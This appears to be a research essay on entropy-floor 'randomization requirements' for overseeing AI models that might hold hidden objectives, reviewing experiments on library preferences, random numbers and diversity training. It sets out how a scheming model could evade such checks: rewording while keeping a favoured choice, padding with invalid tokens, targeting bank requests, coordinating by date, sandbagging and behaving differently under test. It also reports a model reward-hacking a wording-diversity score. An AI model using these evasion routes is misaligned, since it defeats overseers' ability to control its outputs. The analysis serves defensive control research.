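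In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), W. V. Quine considered whether two expressions are synonymous if swapping them never makes a true sentence false. In a language that can only describe what is actually the case, "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" could be swapped this way if they applied to the same animals, though they differ in meaning. Adding the word "necessarily" to the language separates them, but Quine argued that explaining this word already requires an idea of synonymy. Similarly, two programs can agree on every test and still differ, and mutual entailment relies on a similar notion of what *must* be true.

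Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that theories of meaning are contested, but say that many of the difficulties can be set aside for specific models and uses. This is reasonable for questions such as the capital of France, where nobody benefits from a borderline case, but a model with a hidden objective would have a reason to look for one. A useful partition of answers is still possible despite philosophical doubts about synonymy, but those doubts suggest that the language alone won't determine it and that the overseer will have to choose one for a purpose.

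### How much the overseer needs to know

The second premise conflates two kinds of ignorance. An overseer may know that the choice of library could be dangerous without knowing which library is. To build a safe partition, the overseer needs only a list of the properties on which S might depend, not the values that S favours. Two outputs count as the same if they agree on every property in the list. With ten yes-or-no properties, there are at most 1,024 classes and so at most 10 bits of entropy, and variable names add nothing unless they are on the list.

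A commenter on *Unexploitable search* objects that an overseer who has a view about which features go with harmless outputs should reward those features directly. This is right when the overseer knows which value is safer, as they might with automatic updates, but rewarding features directly doesn't help when four libraries all look equally safe. Someone replying in the same discussion accepts that progress probably requires some view of which kinds of output might be dangerous.

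The list can be too short, for instance if it contains only the library and S depends on the update setting. It can also be too long, because the slack under a percentage floor grows with the number of properties, as it does with the length of a program. With 20 yes-or-no properties, a 95 per cent floor lets the model fix one of them completely. A separate floor for each property would prevent this, but would still allow two properties to each look random while always occurring together.

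Whether an incomplete list is good enough depends on what the overseer wants to prevent. The reply distinguishes three aims. The least ambitious is to stop a model from repeatedly suggesting the same few experiments, and a rough partition by topic might achieve that. A more ambitious aim is to make it hard for a model to pick many vulnerabilities that all serve the same side objective. The most ambitious is to make every kind of harmful output rare, which randomization cannot do if harmful outputs are common among the acceptable ones.

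For that intermediate aim, even a partition that misses something can help. Suppose the plan that needs library D in five programs also needs automatic updates in each. If the overseer's partition covers only the choice of library, and that choice must be even and independent, the model can still control every update setting, but its chance of success stays at about one in a thousand. If the overseer requires the 95 per cent floor instead, the chance rises to about 1.3 per cent. If the same floor applies to whole texts rather than to the choice of library, the plan can succeed every time.

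## What experiments show about wording and choice

The calculations so far describe a model that uses the loophole perfectly, varying its wording as much as possible while always choosing library D. Several experiments bear on whether real models do anything similar. Researchers ran them to study software libraries, random numbers and creativity, not randomization requirements, so each gives only part of the answer.

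### One library, a hundred programs

In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to write code without telling them which library to use. In one experiment, each model wrote the initial code for five projects, 100 times per project. The researchers chose projects that several libraries would suit. They sent every request in a fresh session with the model's default settings, so a model's 100 programs for a given project are close to independent draws from one distribution.

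All eight models chose SQLAlchemy, a database library, for the database project. Their choices for the deep learning project differed, although several models never varied their own.

| Model | Most used library, database project | Most used library, deep learning project |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | SQLAlchemy, 100% | TensorFlow, 97% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | SQLAlchemy, 100% | TensorFlow, 85% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SQLAlchemy, 100% | PyTorch, 100% |
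| Claude 3.5 Haiku | SQLAlchemy, 100% | scikit-learn, 82% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SQLAlchemy, 100% | TensorFlow, 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder | SQLAlchemy, 99% | TensorFlow, 100% |
| DeepSeek-LLM | SQLAlchemy, 100% | TensorFlow, 100% |
| Mistral-7B | SQLAlchemy, 100% | Keras, 100% |

Even a model that used SQLAlchemy 97 per cent of the time would have only about a one in twenty chance of producing 100 SQLAlchemy programs in a row. In the earlier example, a model that used its favourite library that often had an entropy of 0.24 bits, so the semantic entropy of this choice is probably no more than about a quarter of a bit.

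SQLAlchemy may be the best library for the job, in which case the other libraries aren't equally acceptable and the repetition is harmless. This explanation works less well for deep learning, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet uses PyTorch every time and three other models use TensorFlow every time. If the request had one best answer, the models would not split this way.

In another experiment, the same models solved 525 programming tasks from a benchmark. Each used only 32 to 39 libraries in total, which Twist and colleagues consider a lack of diversity, but the benchmark's own solutions use only 34. The use of NumPy, a library for numerical work, is better evidence of habit, because it appeared in responses to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions don't use it. The prompt told the models to use an external library, which might have encouraged this, but other versions of the prompt produced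 similar preferences. Twist and colleagues also mention earlier work on provider bias, in which models favour particular cloud services.

These results count the libraries chosen, so they don't measure how much the text of the hundred database programs varied, though the programs were probably not identical. On the database project, all eight models would fail a requirement of at least one bit of entropy in library choice. An overseer who compared a suspect model with seven trusted ones would find that all eight favoured the same library, and would learn nothing about the suspect model's aims.

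Twist and colleagues also asked each model to rank the best libraries for each project, and compared the rankings with the libraries it used when it wrote code. The rankings only weakly predicted which libraries the model used. So an overseer can't measure the entropy of a model's library choices by asking it which library to use, and has to examine its programs instead, even though short answers are much easier to sort by meaning.

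### More entropy, the same favourite number

Asking for random numbers avoids most of the difficulty of sorting answers by meaning, because everyone can agree on the possible choices. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked models for a random whole number from 0 to 10. They compared the base version of Llama 3.1, which had only learned to predict text, with four "aligned" versions, which had been further trained to follow instructions and produce answers that people prefer. "Aligned" here refers only to that training and doesn't imply that a model is free of hidden objectives.

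West and Potts collected 1,500 valid answers from each model, at sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. An even choice among the 11 numbers would have an entropy of 3.46 bits. The base models did not choose perfectly evenly, but the aligned models strongly favoured 7, and Meta's version gave 7 most of the time. χ², the usual measure of distance from an even distribution, was at least roughly ten times as large for the aligned models as for the base models. It is the sum of the squared differences between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. The larger models were further from even than the smaller ones.

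West and Potts tested whether the aligned models simply had too little entropy by raising the temperature of the 8-billion-parameter ones. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. For each aligned model, they tried temperatures from 1 to 3 in steps of 0.5 and used the lowest that made next-token entropy at least as high as the base model's. All four aligned models were still further from an even choice than the base model. West and Potts conclude that the extra entropy had moved probability to invalid answers.

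For example, suppose a model gives 7 a probability of 0.9 and each of the other ten numbers 0.009. It spreads the remaining 0.01 evenly over 10,000 tokens that are not valid answers.

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the next token (bits) | 0.95 | 12.2 |
| Probability of an invalid answer | 1% | 84% |
| Share of 7 among valid answers | 91% | 50% |
| Entropy over valid answers (bits) | 0.74 | 2.66 |

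Token entropy rises by more than 11 bits and ends far above the 3.46 bits of an even choice, but half the valid answers are still 7. Almost all the new entropy comes from the 10,000 invalid tokens. None of them is very likely at either temperature, but together they take up most of the probability.

Producing invalid tokens is a different way to meet an entropy floor from rewording, since an invalid token isn't another way of writing 7. Both work because the overseer counts outcomes unrelated to the choice. Discarding invalid answers would stop them from counting toward the floor only if the overseer measured entropy over the remaining answers.

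When West and Potts asked for ten random numbers in a row, the aligned models looked much better, but they achieved this by avoiding repeats. At 70 billion parameters, three of the four had a lower χ² than the base model. The most common number of repeated integers in a sequence was zero for every aligned model, and three for the base models and for truly random draws. Ten truly random draws from 11 numbers contain no repeats in only about 1 of every 650 sequences.

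A rule against repeats makes later numbers easier to predict. After nine different numbers, only two of the eleven remain, so the tenth has at most 1 bit of entropy instead of 3.46. The rule limits the entropy of all ten numbers to 25.3 bits instead of 34.6, even if every number appears equally often overall. Similarly, an overseer who saw an even tally of libraries over many requests could overestimate the entropy of the choices if the model could see its earlier ones.

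West and Potts also had the models play 500 ten-round games of rock paper scissors. The opponent could see the model's probabilities and always played the move that would beat the model's most likely one. The researchers calculated each move's probability by adding the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin it, so "Rock" and "rock" counted as the same choice. A player who chose each move with equal probability would lose a third of the rounds on average. The 70-billion-parameter base model lost 49 per cent, and Meta's aligned version lost 67 per cent. This measurement is close to what a randomization requirement needs, because it uses the model's own distribution over choices for a single request. It works here because the game has only three moves and the model states its move within a few words.

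### When training for quality removes choices

Ordinary training for quality can reduce the number of different choices a model makes while its wording stays almost as varied. Li and colleagues measured both. Their trained model recommended Bellroy twice, giving different reasons each time.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 requests from real conversations. Their baseline method was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes eight answers to each request and a separate reward model scores their quality. GRPO makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

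The researchers counted choices with NoveltyBench, whose classifier groups two answers together if a reader of one would not gain from seeing the other. They measured wording by the number of distinct four-word sequences, adjusted for length.

| | Distinct answers, 8B | Distinct four-word sequences, 8B | Distinct answers, 70B | Distinct four-word sequences, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.28 | 93.9% | 2.95 | 91.7% |
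| GRPO, quality only | 2.08 | 92.8% | 2.31 | 94.6% |
| DARLING, quality and diversity | 5.49 | 96.0% | 4.26 | 95.3% |

Training the smaller model for quality alone removed about 60 per cent of its distinct answers but barely changed its score for variety of wording. Since k groups can have at most log₂ k bits of entropy, the average semantic entropy in these samples was at most 2.4 bits before training and 1.1 bits after. In the larger model, the wording became more varied while the answers became less varied.

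This is the clearest evidence that ordinary models can keep varying their wording while making fewer different choices, but it doesn't directly measure surface entropy. Nearly all four-word sequences are distinct in every model's output, so the score can barely change, and it doesn't reflect how probable each text is.

The two Bellroy answers after training name the same shop in different words, so they fit this pattern better than the four "Amazon" answers from the 70-billion-parameter model. The "Amazon" answers are not an example of it because their wording was identical. Surface entropy and semantic entropy were both zero in that sample, and even a crude check on wording would have caught the repetition.

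### Rewarding different meanings

The training method that Li and colleagues propose, Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning (DARLING), adds a reward for differing from the other answers in the group. They trained a classifier to decide whether two answers are equivalent, using the same human labels as NoveltyBench but allowing much longer texts. The diversity of an answer is the share of the other answers that differ from it:

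Div(yᵢ) = (number of other answers that differ from yᵢ) / (n − 1),

where n is the number of answers in the group. In their example, a model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them play on the double meaning of "bug". Each of those two differs from two of the other three jokes, so its diversity is 2/3. The remaining jokes each have a diversity of 1.

The method then multiplies diversity by quality:

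reward = r(x, yᵢ) × Div(yᵢ).

Suppose a group contains seven programs built on library D and one built on A, all with a quality of 0.9. If the classifier sorts programs by library, the program with A differs from all seven others and gets the full 0.9. Each program with D differs from only one of the other seven and gets about 0.13. The average is 0.225, so training makes A more likely and D less likely.

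More generally, an answer whose choice has probability p receives an average reward of 0.9 × (1 − p). Rare choices therefore earn more than common ones until all four libraries have a probability of 25 per cent. This calculation leaves out the method's penalty for departing from the original model. The number of wordings doesn't affect the balance, so this reward would lead to an even split between the two choices with 8 and 2 wordings, instead of 80/20.

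With DARLING, the smaller model gave an average of 5.49 distinct answers, slightly more than before any training. Its answers also improved in quality, with a win rate of 55.2 per cent on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which another language model compares answers. The win rate was 48.7 per cent with GRPO and 31.9 per cent for the original model.

The 5.49 score is somewhat circular, because the classifier used for the reward and the one used for scoring were trained on the same human labels. A model that exploited a mistake both classifiers make, such as counting a new rationale as a new answer, would also score well.

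Li and colleagues' results on competition mathematics don't have this problem, because a program checks the final answers. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with a separate classifier that compares mathematical solutions. Averaged over four competitions, the chance that at least one of 128 attempts was correct rose from 53.4 per cent with GRPO to 61.0 per cent with DARLING. Rewording a wrong solution wouldn't make it right, so the model must have been trying approaches that differed in more than wording.

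### What happens when the reward is for wording

Li and colleagues also tried replacing the classifier with a reward for varied wording, which comes close to testing the loophole directly. They measured an answer's diversity as the share of its four-word sequences that appeared in no other answer to the same request.

DARLING differs from the baseline that gave 2.08 distinct answers in more than its reward. The baseline, like standard GRPO, divides each answer's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation, and DARLING leaves out this division. When all the answers have nearly the same quality, the division turns tiny and possibly random differences into large ones. To compare the rewards fairly, the researchers ran each one with and without the division.

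| Diversity reward | Distinct answers, with division | Distinct answers, without division | Distinct four-word sequences, without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.08 | 2.28 | 94.1% |
| New four-word sequences | 2.79 | 3.59 | 95.6% |
| Classifier | 3.35 | 5.49 | 96.0% |

Without the division, the reward for wording produced nearly the same variety of wording as the classifier, but only 3.59 distinct answers instead of 5.49. The two models were also similar in quality, with AlpacaEval win rates of 53.8 and 55.2 per cent. An overseer who checked only quality and wording would have had little reason to prefer either model.

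Even so, the reward for wording achieved about 40 per cent of the classifier's gain over no diversity reward. Another method in the comparison, which gives more reward to answers the model was unlikely to write, also works on strings and reached 3.53. So in ordinary models, rewarding unusual text produces some new choices. This makes sense because recommending a different shop is an easy way to use different words, and nothing discouraged the models from doing so.

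The table also shows that the choice of reward explains only part of DARLING's success. With the division left in, the classifier's advantage over the reward for wording shrinks from 1.90 distinct answers to 0.56. A good definition of meaning may therefore achieve little if the training method amplifies noise in the quality scores.

On mathematics, the reward for varied wording slightly lowered the chance of a correct answer on a single attempt, from 23.4 per cent with GRPO to 22.5 per cent, while DARLING raised it to 26.9 per cent. When Li and colleagues read the solutions, they found that the model often earned the reward by switching to another language or adding remarks about how difficult the problem was, neither of which changes how the problem is solved. Training had reinforced text that raised the score. The model had no hidden objective and presumably no plan to deceive anyone.

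### Conversations at high temperature

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model talk to one another for hundreds of rounds with no assigned topic or task. They measured wording by counting the different words used so far. They measured meaning by encoding each block of ten rounds as a vector and calculating the cosine distance between blocks, which is 0 when two vectors point in the same direction. Within-run diversity is a block's distance from the start of its own conversation, and cross-run diversity is the distance between separate conversations at the same stage.

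The researchers tested five temperatures from 0 to 2, running three 200-round conversations for each model at each temperature. These are the results for two of the models at temperatures 0 and 2.

| | Increase in vocabulary | Within-run diversity | Cross-run diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, temperature 0 to 2 | about 36-fold | 0.15 to 0.02 | 0.45 to 0.02 |
| GPT-4-mini, temperature 0 to 2 | about 21-fold | 0.11 to 0.03 | 0.27 to 0.04 |

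Much of the text at temperature 2 was incoherent, so these numbers may not show models repeating themselves in more varied language. The examples that Kong and colleagues print mix unrelated words, scraps of code and several alphabets. Random fragments greatly increase the count of different words. They may also explain the low distances, because an encoder could place any two long jumbles of fragments close together. Such jumbles express no choice, so a low distance between them doesn't mean that they express the same choice in different words.

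Intermediate temperatures generally gave more within-run diversity than either extreme, so comparing only 0 and 2 leaves out the settings that gave the most diversity. Kong and colleagues say the result doesn't show that raising the temperature generally reduces semantic diversity. They also checked their distance measure by having two language models judge 200 pairs of blocks, and the judgements agreed well with the distances. But those blocks came from conversations at the default temperature of 0.9, so the check doesn't establish what the distances mean for incoherent text.

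The conversations at the default temperature are better evidence. Kong and colleagues ran 15 of them for 1,000 rounds each with five models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In the last 200 rounds, the models were still adding 0.7 new words per 100, about twice as many as random draws from the same vocabulary would produce. Yet the second half of a conversation stayed close to its opening, at an average distance of 0.19. In a separate analysis based on word counts instead of the encoder, the effective number of topics in a block fell from 2.4 to 1.6.

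The researchers gave groups of models six questions from Reddit and compared their discussions with the original threads. The human discussions moved further from their starting point, with an average distance of 0.51 compared with 0.37 for the models. Adjusting for the larger number of people in the Reddit threads reduced the difference only slightly.

Even this evidence comes from conversations that stay near one subject, where each round depends on the earlier ones. A randomization requirement concerns how a model would choose among acceptable answers if it received the same request again. Cross-run diversity is closer to that, but it doesn't measure randomness either. Separate conversations between copies of Phi-4 had a cross-run diversity of 0.45 even at temperature 0, where a model always takes its most likely token. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the names and identifiers assigned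 to the speakers, which differed between runs and sent the conversations in different directions. This variation is predictable from the request, so it adds almost nothing to the entropy for any single request.

Instructing the models not to repeat earlier topics or styles didn't consistently increase variety. Changing Llama-3-8B's sampling procedure to penalize text that resembled recent messages expanded its vocabulary, but within-run diversity fell from 0.144 to 0.110, and cross-run diversity fell from 0.214 to 0.108.

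### Nonsense that scores as diversity

Kong and colleagues also trained Qwen-7B directly for semantic diversity. At each step, the model wrote six possible messages. The reward was higher for messages that differed in meaning from the previous two rounds, from the other speakers and from the opening of the conversation. A penalty discouraged the model from departing too far from its original behaviour, but no part of the reward measured quality.

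This was the only intervention that significantly increased cross-run diversity, by 0.26. Diversity rose because each run degenerated into its own kind of repetitive nonsense, with almost nothing new being produced within a run. An excerpt from one run consists largely of the words "next step" in English and Chinese, mixed with fragments of code. An excerpt from another repeatedly uses the word "mathematical".

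Within-run diversity also seemed to improve, by 0.40, when the researchers measured each block's distance from the first ten rounds, but this was because the model had made one large jump into nonsense and stayed there. When they measured from the second ten rounds instead, the gain shrank to 0.09 and was no longer statistically significant.

The same kind of distance measure gave incoherent text a cross-run diversity close to zero in the temperature experiment but a high one after this training. This is probably because each high-temperature run drew fragments from everywhere, while each run after training tended to use its own set of fragments. A measure based on meaning is unreliable for text with no clear meaning, and can underestimate or overestimate its diversity.

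DARLING avoided this failure, plausibly because it multiplies the quality and diversity rewards. If a nonsensical answer scores near zero for quality, its total reward is near zero however unusual it is. But the two experiments also differ in their models, tasks and training, so they don't isolate the effect of multiplication. When the DARLING researchers added the two rewards instead, the method worked almost as well, with 5.23 distinct answers compared with 5.49. Including quality in the reward may therefore matter more than how it is combined with diversity.

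### Habits and hidden objectives

None of these experiments tested a model with a hidden objective and a reason to keep its choice. The favourite libraries and the preference for 7 look like habits, and a method that changes a habit may not change a choice that a model has a reason to keep.

Like other methods that learn only from samples, the DARLING reward can't reinforce a choice that the model never makes. Habits usually leave some variation to reinforce, but a model that understood the training could avoid A altogether, a form of exploration hacking. If the model used another library once in a thousand programs, only about one group in 125 would contain an alternative.

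The reward for wording could also be less effective for a model that wanted to keep recommending D, since the model would have a reason to vary only the rest of its text. The reward achieved 40 per cent of the classifier's gain, but would probably achieve less with such a model.

A model may also behave differently in tests than in use. One with a hidden objective could choose evenly on requests that look like tests and use D on requests from a bank, though nothing suggests that Llama's preference for 7 depends on being measured. An informative experiment would give a model a known hidden preference, train it with one reward for wording and another for meaning, then look for the preference on requests unlike those used in training. The vulnerable-code test proposed for Pfau and Irving's game has part of this design, but a model that learns vulnerabilities by imitation may acquire only another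 habit.

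## Stating an entropy requirement over meanings

Rewarding a model for different meanings makes its choices more varied but doesn't guarantee any particular amount of variety. A requirement has to name an amount. Suppose an overseer has settled on a partition, such as one class for each library, and can reliably tell which class a program belongs to. The natural rule is an entropy floor on the class C of the answer to each request x:

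H(C | X = x) ≥ h.

The overseer still has to decide which kind of entropy to use, what to count as part of x, how large to make h and how to check that a model complies. A mistake in any of these can let a model keep choosing its usual library, even if the partition is perfect.

### Six bits with a favourite

Suppose one model chooses evenly among 64 acceptable answers. A second model gives one answer half the time and spreads the other half evenly over 1,024 others. The second model's Shannon entropy is

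0.5 × log₂ 2 + 0.5 × log₂ 2,048 = 0.5 + 5.5 = 6 bits,

which is also the entropy of the first. Both models pass a six-bit floor, although the second returns its favourite 32 times as often as the first returns any answer.

Shannon entropy is an average, so a long tail of rare answers can keep it high even when one answer is very common. If the tail contained about a million answers (2²⁰) instead of 1,024, the entropy would rise to 11 bits, but the most common answer would still appear half the time.

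Min-entropy depends only on the most likely outcome:

H∞ = −log₂(largest probability).

The first model has 6 bits of min-entropy and the second has 1 bit. A min-entropy floor of b bits means no class has a probability above 2⁻ᵇ. This limit applies to every class, so the overseer doesn't have to guess which one serves the hidden objective.

Cryptographers use min-entropy for a similar reason. Adibi and Krysta (2026) point out in *Tight Sample Bounds for Rényi and Min-Entropy Estimation* that a source of random keys can have high average uncertainty and still be insecure if one outcome is too likely. The US standards institute NIST (2023) measures entropy as min-entropy throughout its guidance on generating random bits.

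The choice of measure matters more when there are more options. The table shows how often the most frequent option can appear when entropy must be at least 95 per cent of its maximum.

| Acceptable classes | Even choice | 95% Shannon floor | 95% min-entropy floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 42% | 27% |
| 1,025 | 0.10% | 9.5% | 0.14% |

With four libraries, the Shannon floor allows the most frequent option to appear up to 1.7 times as often as it would under an even choice, but with 1,025 options that limit rises to about 97 times as often.

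A min-entropy floor also limits harm when several classes are harmful. No published proposal for randomization seems to include this bound, but it takes only two steps. If m of N acceptable classes are harmful and none can exceed 2⁻ᵇ, the total probability of harm is at most m × 2⁻ᵇ. Writing the floor as b = log₂ N − δ, where δ is the permitted shortfall in bits, gives

probability of harm ≤ 2^δ × m/N.

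Since m/N is the rate under an even choice, a shortfall of half a bit can raise harm by at most 41 per cent, and a shortfall of one bit can at most double it. These bounds assume that harm depends only on the class and that the classifier doesn't split one choice into several groups.

### Random given what?

Suppose a model always uses library A for hospitals and always uses D for banks. If half the requests come from each, the pooled programs have 1 bit of entropy, but each request has 0 bits. The general identity is

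H(C) = H(C | X) + I(C; X),

where I(C; X) is the information that the request gives about the choice. In this example, the whole bit comes from that second term. Pooling therefore gives a model credit for being selective, which is exactly what a model needs if it wants to target banks.

Averaging the entropy of individual requests isn't enough either. If 1 per cent of requests come from banks, a model that always uses D for banks and chooses evenly for everyone else has an average of 1.98 bits out of a possible 2. The floor has to hold for each request. An overseer who can only check a sample may miss rare exceptions. If the model breaks the rule on one request in 1,000, the overseer has to check about 3,000 randomly selected requests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one violation.

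The same problem arises over a series of requests. Suppose a model chooses evenly among the four libraries for the first of five programs, then uses the same library for the other four. Across many fresh runs, each program's library has 2 bits of entropy. But the five choices together also have only 2 bits, while independent choices would have 10. All five programs use D in a quarter of runs, compared with about one in a thousand if the choices were independent.

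To prevent this, the floor has to apply to each choice given everything the model could see when making it, including its own earlier choices. If no class then has a probability above 2⁻ᵇ at any step, the probability of any particular sequence of k choices is at most 2⁻ᵏᵇ, even if the model adapts its later choices to its earlier ones. With a floor of 1.5 bits, the five-program plan succeeds at most 0.55 per cent of the time.

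Choices made in separate sessions aren't necessarily independent. Copies of a model that never communicate could all choose a library according to the date, using each library equally often over a year but the same one in every program written on a given day. An overseer who pooled tests from different days would measure high entropy, even though repeating the same request with the same date would always produce the same choice. The requirement should therefore apply to entropy conditional on the date, the customer's name, stored notes and the results of earlier tool calls.

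However, the condition should leave out reasoning that the model samples while making the current choice. A model might generate reasoning that varies randomly, then choose a library based on it. The final choice may be entirely predictable from that reasoning but can still be random given only the request. If the reasoning is available to a later step, it becomes part of the history for that step.

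Hardware engineers also deal with outputs that depend on earlier ones. NIST's standard for entropy sources, *Recommendation for the Entropy Sources Used for Random Bit Generation* (Sönmez Turan, Barker and colleagues, 2018), has separate tracks for data that are independent and identically distributed and data that aren't. Four of the standard's ten estimators use prediction.

An overseer could apply this idea by training a predictor to guess, from the request and the history, which library a model will choose. Under a 2-bit min-entropy floor, no predictor can be right more than 25 per cent of the time in the long run, so one that is right 60 per cent of the time shows that the model has broken the rule. A predictor's failure is much weaker evidence that the model has followed the rule, because encrypted choices look random to anyone without the key.

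In the NIST workshop slides *SP 800-90B Entropy Source Validation Workshop*, Hall (2021) quotes the standard's caution that its estimates rely on statistical assumptions. Those assumptions are easier to defend for electrical noise than for a model that may know how the overseer tests it.

### How high to set the floor

A model choosing only among three acceptable options can reach at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, of entropy. If the overseer requires 2 bits, the model has to give some unacceptable answers. A min-entropy floor of 2 bits limits each acceptable choice to 25 per cent, so at least a quarter of the answers must be unacceptable. A Shannon floor of 2 bits requires fewer, since a model could meet it by spreading 2.8 per cent of its answers across 1,000 kinds of faulty program. Min-entropy is better at preventing a model from favouring one choice, but a floor set too high forces more unacceptable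 answers.

A fixed floor can also be too low for tasks with many answers. Questions in the POTATO collection of McCabe and colleagues have up to 722 classes of correct answer, which allow up to 9.5 bits of entropy. On a question with 722 classes, a floor of 2 bits of min-entropy would let one class appear 25 per cent of the time, about 180 times its share under a uniform choice. The floor therefore has to vary with the task. For example, it could be log₂ N(x) − δ bits of min-entropy, where N(x) is the number of acceptable classes for request x and δ is the permitted shortfall from the maximum.

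Somebody then has to estimate N(x). The ecological correction that McCabe and colleagues adapted rests on the Good–Turing formula, which treats the share of samples whose class appeared only once as an estimate of the probability of classes not yet seen. If n samples contain k classes, f₁ of which appeared once, the estimated total is

N ≈ kn / (n − f₁).

For ten answers in groups of four, three, one, one and one, k is 5 and f₁ is 3, so the estimate is about 7. The formula fails when every answer has a different meaning, because the denominator is then zero. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine it with a count based on how strongly the answers entail one another, and take the larger of the two when both exist.

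Small samples need a correction like this. McCabe and colleagues calculate that ten answers should miss at least one meaning on average if there are more than four meanings and their frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common meaning is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent as the first, and so on.

*Mind the Unseen Mass* (Pan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) combines the Good–Turing approach with a different measure of similarity between answers. It compares estimates from small samples with the number of meanings found in 100 answers. The table gives the average error in the number of meanings.

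| Answers sampled | Plain count | Good–Turing | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.18 | 3.66 | 2.86 |
| 10 | 3.65 | 3.30 | 3.01 |
| 50 | 1.54 | 1.43 | 1.14 |

The new method was the most accurate at each sample size, but with ten answers it was still wrong by about three meanings. An error that large could matter a great deal for an entropy floor. If six choices are acceptable and the overseer counts only three, the floor is one bit too low and the model is allowed to choose a favourite twice as often.

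These methods also estimate how many meanings a model would eventually produce, which can be far fewer than the number of acceptable answers. If a model always uses D, every sample falls into one class, f₁ is zero and the Good–Turing estimate is one. The floor would then be zero bits and the model would pass, so an overseer shouldn't set the floor from samples of the model the floor is meant to constrain.

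Another approach is to raise the entropy floor for each request until performance drops, as *Unexploitable search* describes for hash constraints. But a model could undermine this by deliberately underperforming, which is a concern for UK AISI. If 64 libraries would work and the model writes good programs with only four of them, the overseer may conclude that 2 bits is the limit. D can then appear in 25 per cent of programs instead of 1.6 per cent. Each time the model halves the apparent number of acceptable choices, it doubles the rate at which it can use D.

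A partial defence is to count acceptable answers from any source. One working program built on library A proves that A is acceptable, whether a person, an older model or the suspect model wrote it. The suspect model can't remove options that others have already demonstrated, though it can still hide those that only it could find. If a weaker model succeeds with A and the suspect model repeatedly fails, that is also evidence of deliberate underperformance. The defence works well for libraries but poorly for research that only the suspect model can do.

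### What ten samples can show

Suppose the overseer wants to test whether a model meets a six-bit floor. Ten samples can't show this, because their measured entropy is at most 3.32 bits. With 64 samples, the measured entropy would reach 6 bits only if every answer belonged to a different class. A model that chose evenly among 64 classes would repeat some of them and score about 5.2 bits on average.

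Weighting the samples by the model's own probabilities doesn't solve this, because McCabe and colleagues found the same pattern of underestimation in that version.

The number of samples such tests need depends on k, the number of possible classes. *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation* (2014) gives a number that grows as k/log k for Shannon entropy. Adibi and Krysta proved that min-entropy needs k log k in the worst case, correcting an earlier claim that k/log k was enough. The table shows how quickly these requirements grow. It leaves out constant factors and the dependence on accuracy, so its figures aren't actual sample sizes.

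| Task | Growth | k = 1,024 | k = 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test whether a choice is even | √k | 32 | 1,024 |
| Estimate Shannon entropy | k/log₂ k | 102 | 52,429 |
| Estimate min-entropy | k log₂ k | 10,240 | 20,971,520 |

The measure that best limits a favourite is therefore the hardest to estimate. In the worst case, one unknown class is slightly more likely than the others. Some ordinary classes will also appear unusually often by chance, so it takes many samples to identify the real favourite.

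A strong favourite is much easier to detect. Adibi and Krysta show that the number of samples needed depends mainly on 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely class, rather than on the number of classes. Suppose an overseer draws 20 answers and rejects the model if any class appears five or more times. A model that uses D half the time fails 99.4 per cent of the time, while one that chooses evenly among 64 libraries fails less than once in 1,000 tests. If D were only twice as likely as each of the others, the overseer would need about 2,000 answers to keep both kinds of error below 10 per cent.

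Another simple test counts pairs of matching answers. Twenty answers form 190 pairs. An even choice among 64 classes produces about three matching pairs on average, while a model that uses D half the time and spreads the rest evenly over the others produces about 48. *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues, 2016) shows that this kind of test needs a number of samples proportional to √k/ε², and that no test can do better by more than a constant factor. Here k is the number of classes and ε is the smallest departure from an even choice that the test must detect.

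The constant in their proof is 3,200, which gives 25,600 samples for 64 classes even when ε is 1. The proof has to cover every departure of that size, including those where no single class is strongly favoured, and its constant is probably larger than necessary. The growth rates are more useful for comparing tests than for planning one.

Pairs of answers can also be used to estimate collision entropy, a compromise between Shannon entropy and min-entropy. It equals minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that two independent answers match. Adibi and Krysta's results imply that the number of samples needed to estimate it grows only as √k. If one class has probability p, two answers match at least p² of the time, so a collision entropy of H₂ bits guarantees that p is at most 2^(−H₂/2). A minimum of 6 bits therefore limits every class to a probability of at most one eighth. The model that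 gave one answer half the time would fail because its collision entropy is 2 bits, though its Shannon entropy is 6 bits.

The floor allows some shortfall, so an overseer needs a test that accepts choices close enough to even, not only perfectly even ones. *Testing probability distributions underlying aggregated data* (Canonne and Rubinfeld, 2014) compares the two problems. With samples alone, distinguishing a perfectly even choice among k options from a very uneven one takes about √k samples, but distinguishing a choice that is close enough to even from one that is too far from it takes about k/log k.

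All this favours a partition with few classes. Even then, the overseer has to repeat the test for many different requests. Checking every program with 20 answers per request would take about 20 times as much compute as running the assistant normally.

### Reading the probabilities directly

A developer can draw samples from its model and also calculate the probability the model assigns to any text. Canonne and Rubinfeld study testing with this kind of "dual access". It reduces the number of queries needed to test whether a choice is even from √k/ε² to 1/ε, which doesn't depend on k. The number needed to estimate Shannon entropy grows roughly as the square of log k. Many of their methods still work if the reported probabilities contain moderate errors.

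This is because a single sample now carries more information. If a model uses D half the time, a single sample of D, with its reported probability of 0.5, is enough to show that the model is below a 2-bit min-entropy floor. The chance that none of five samples is D is only 3 per cent.

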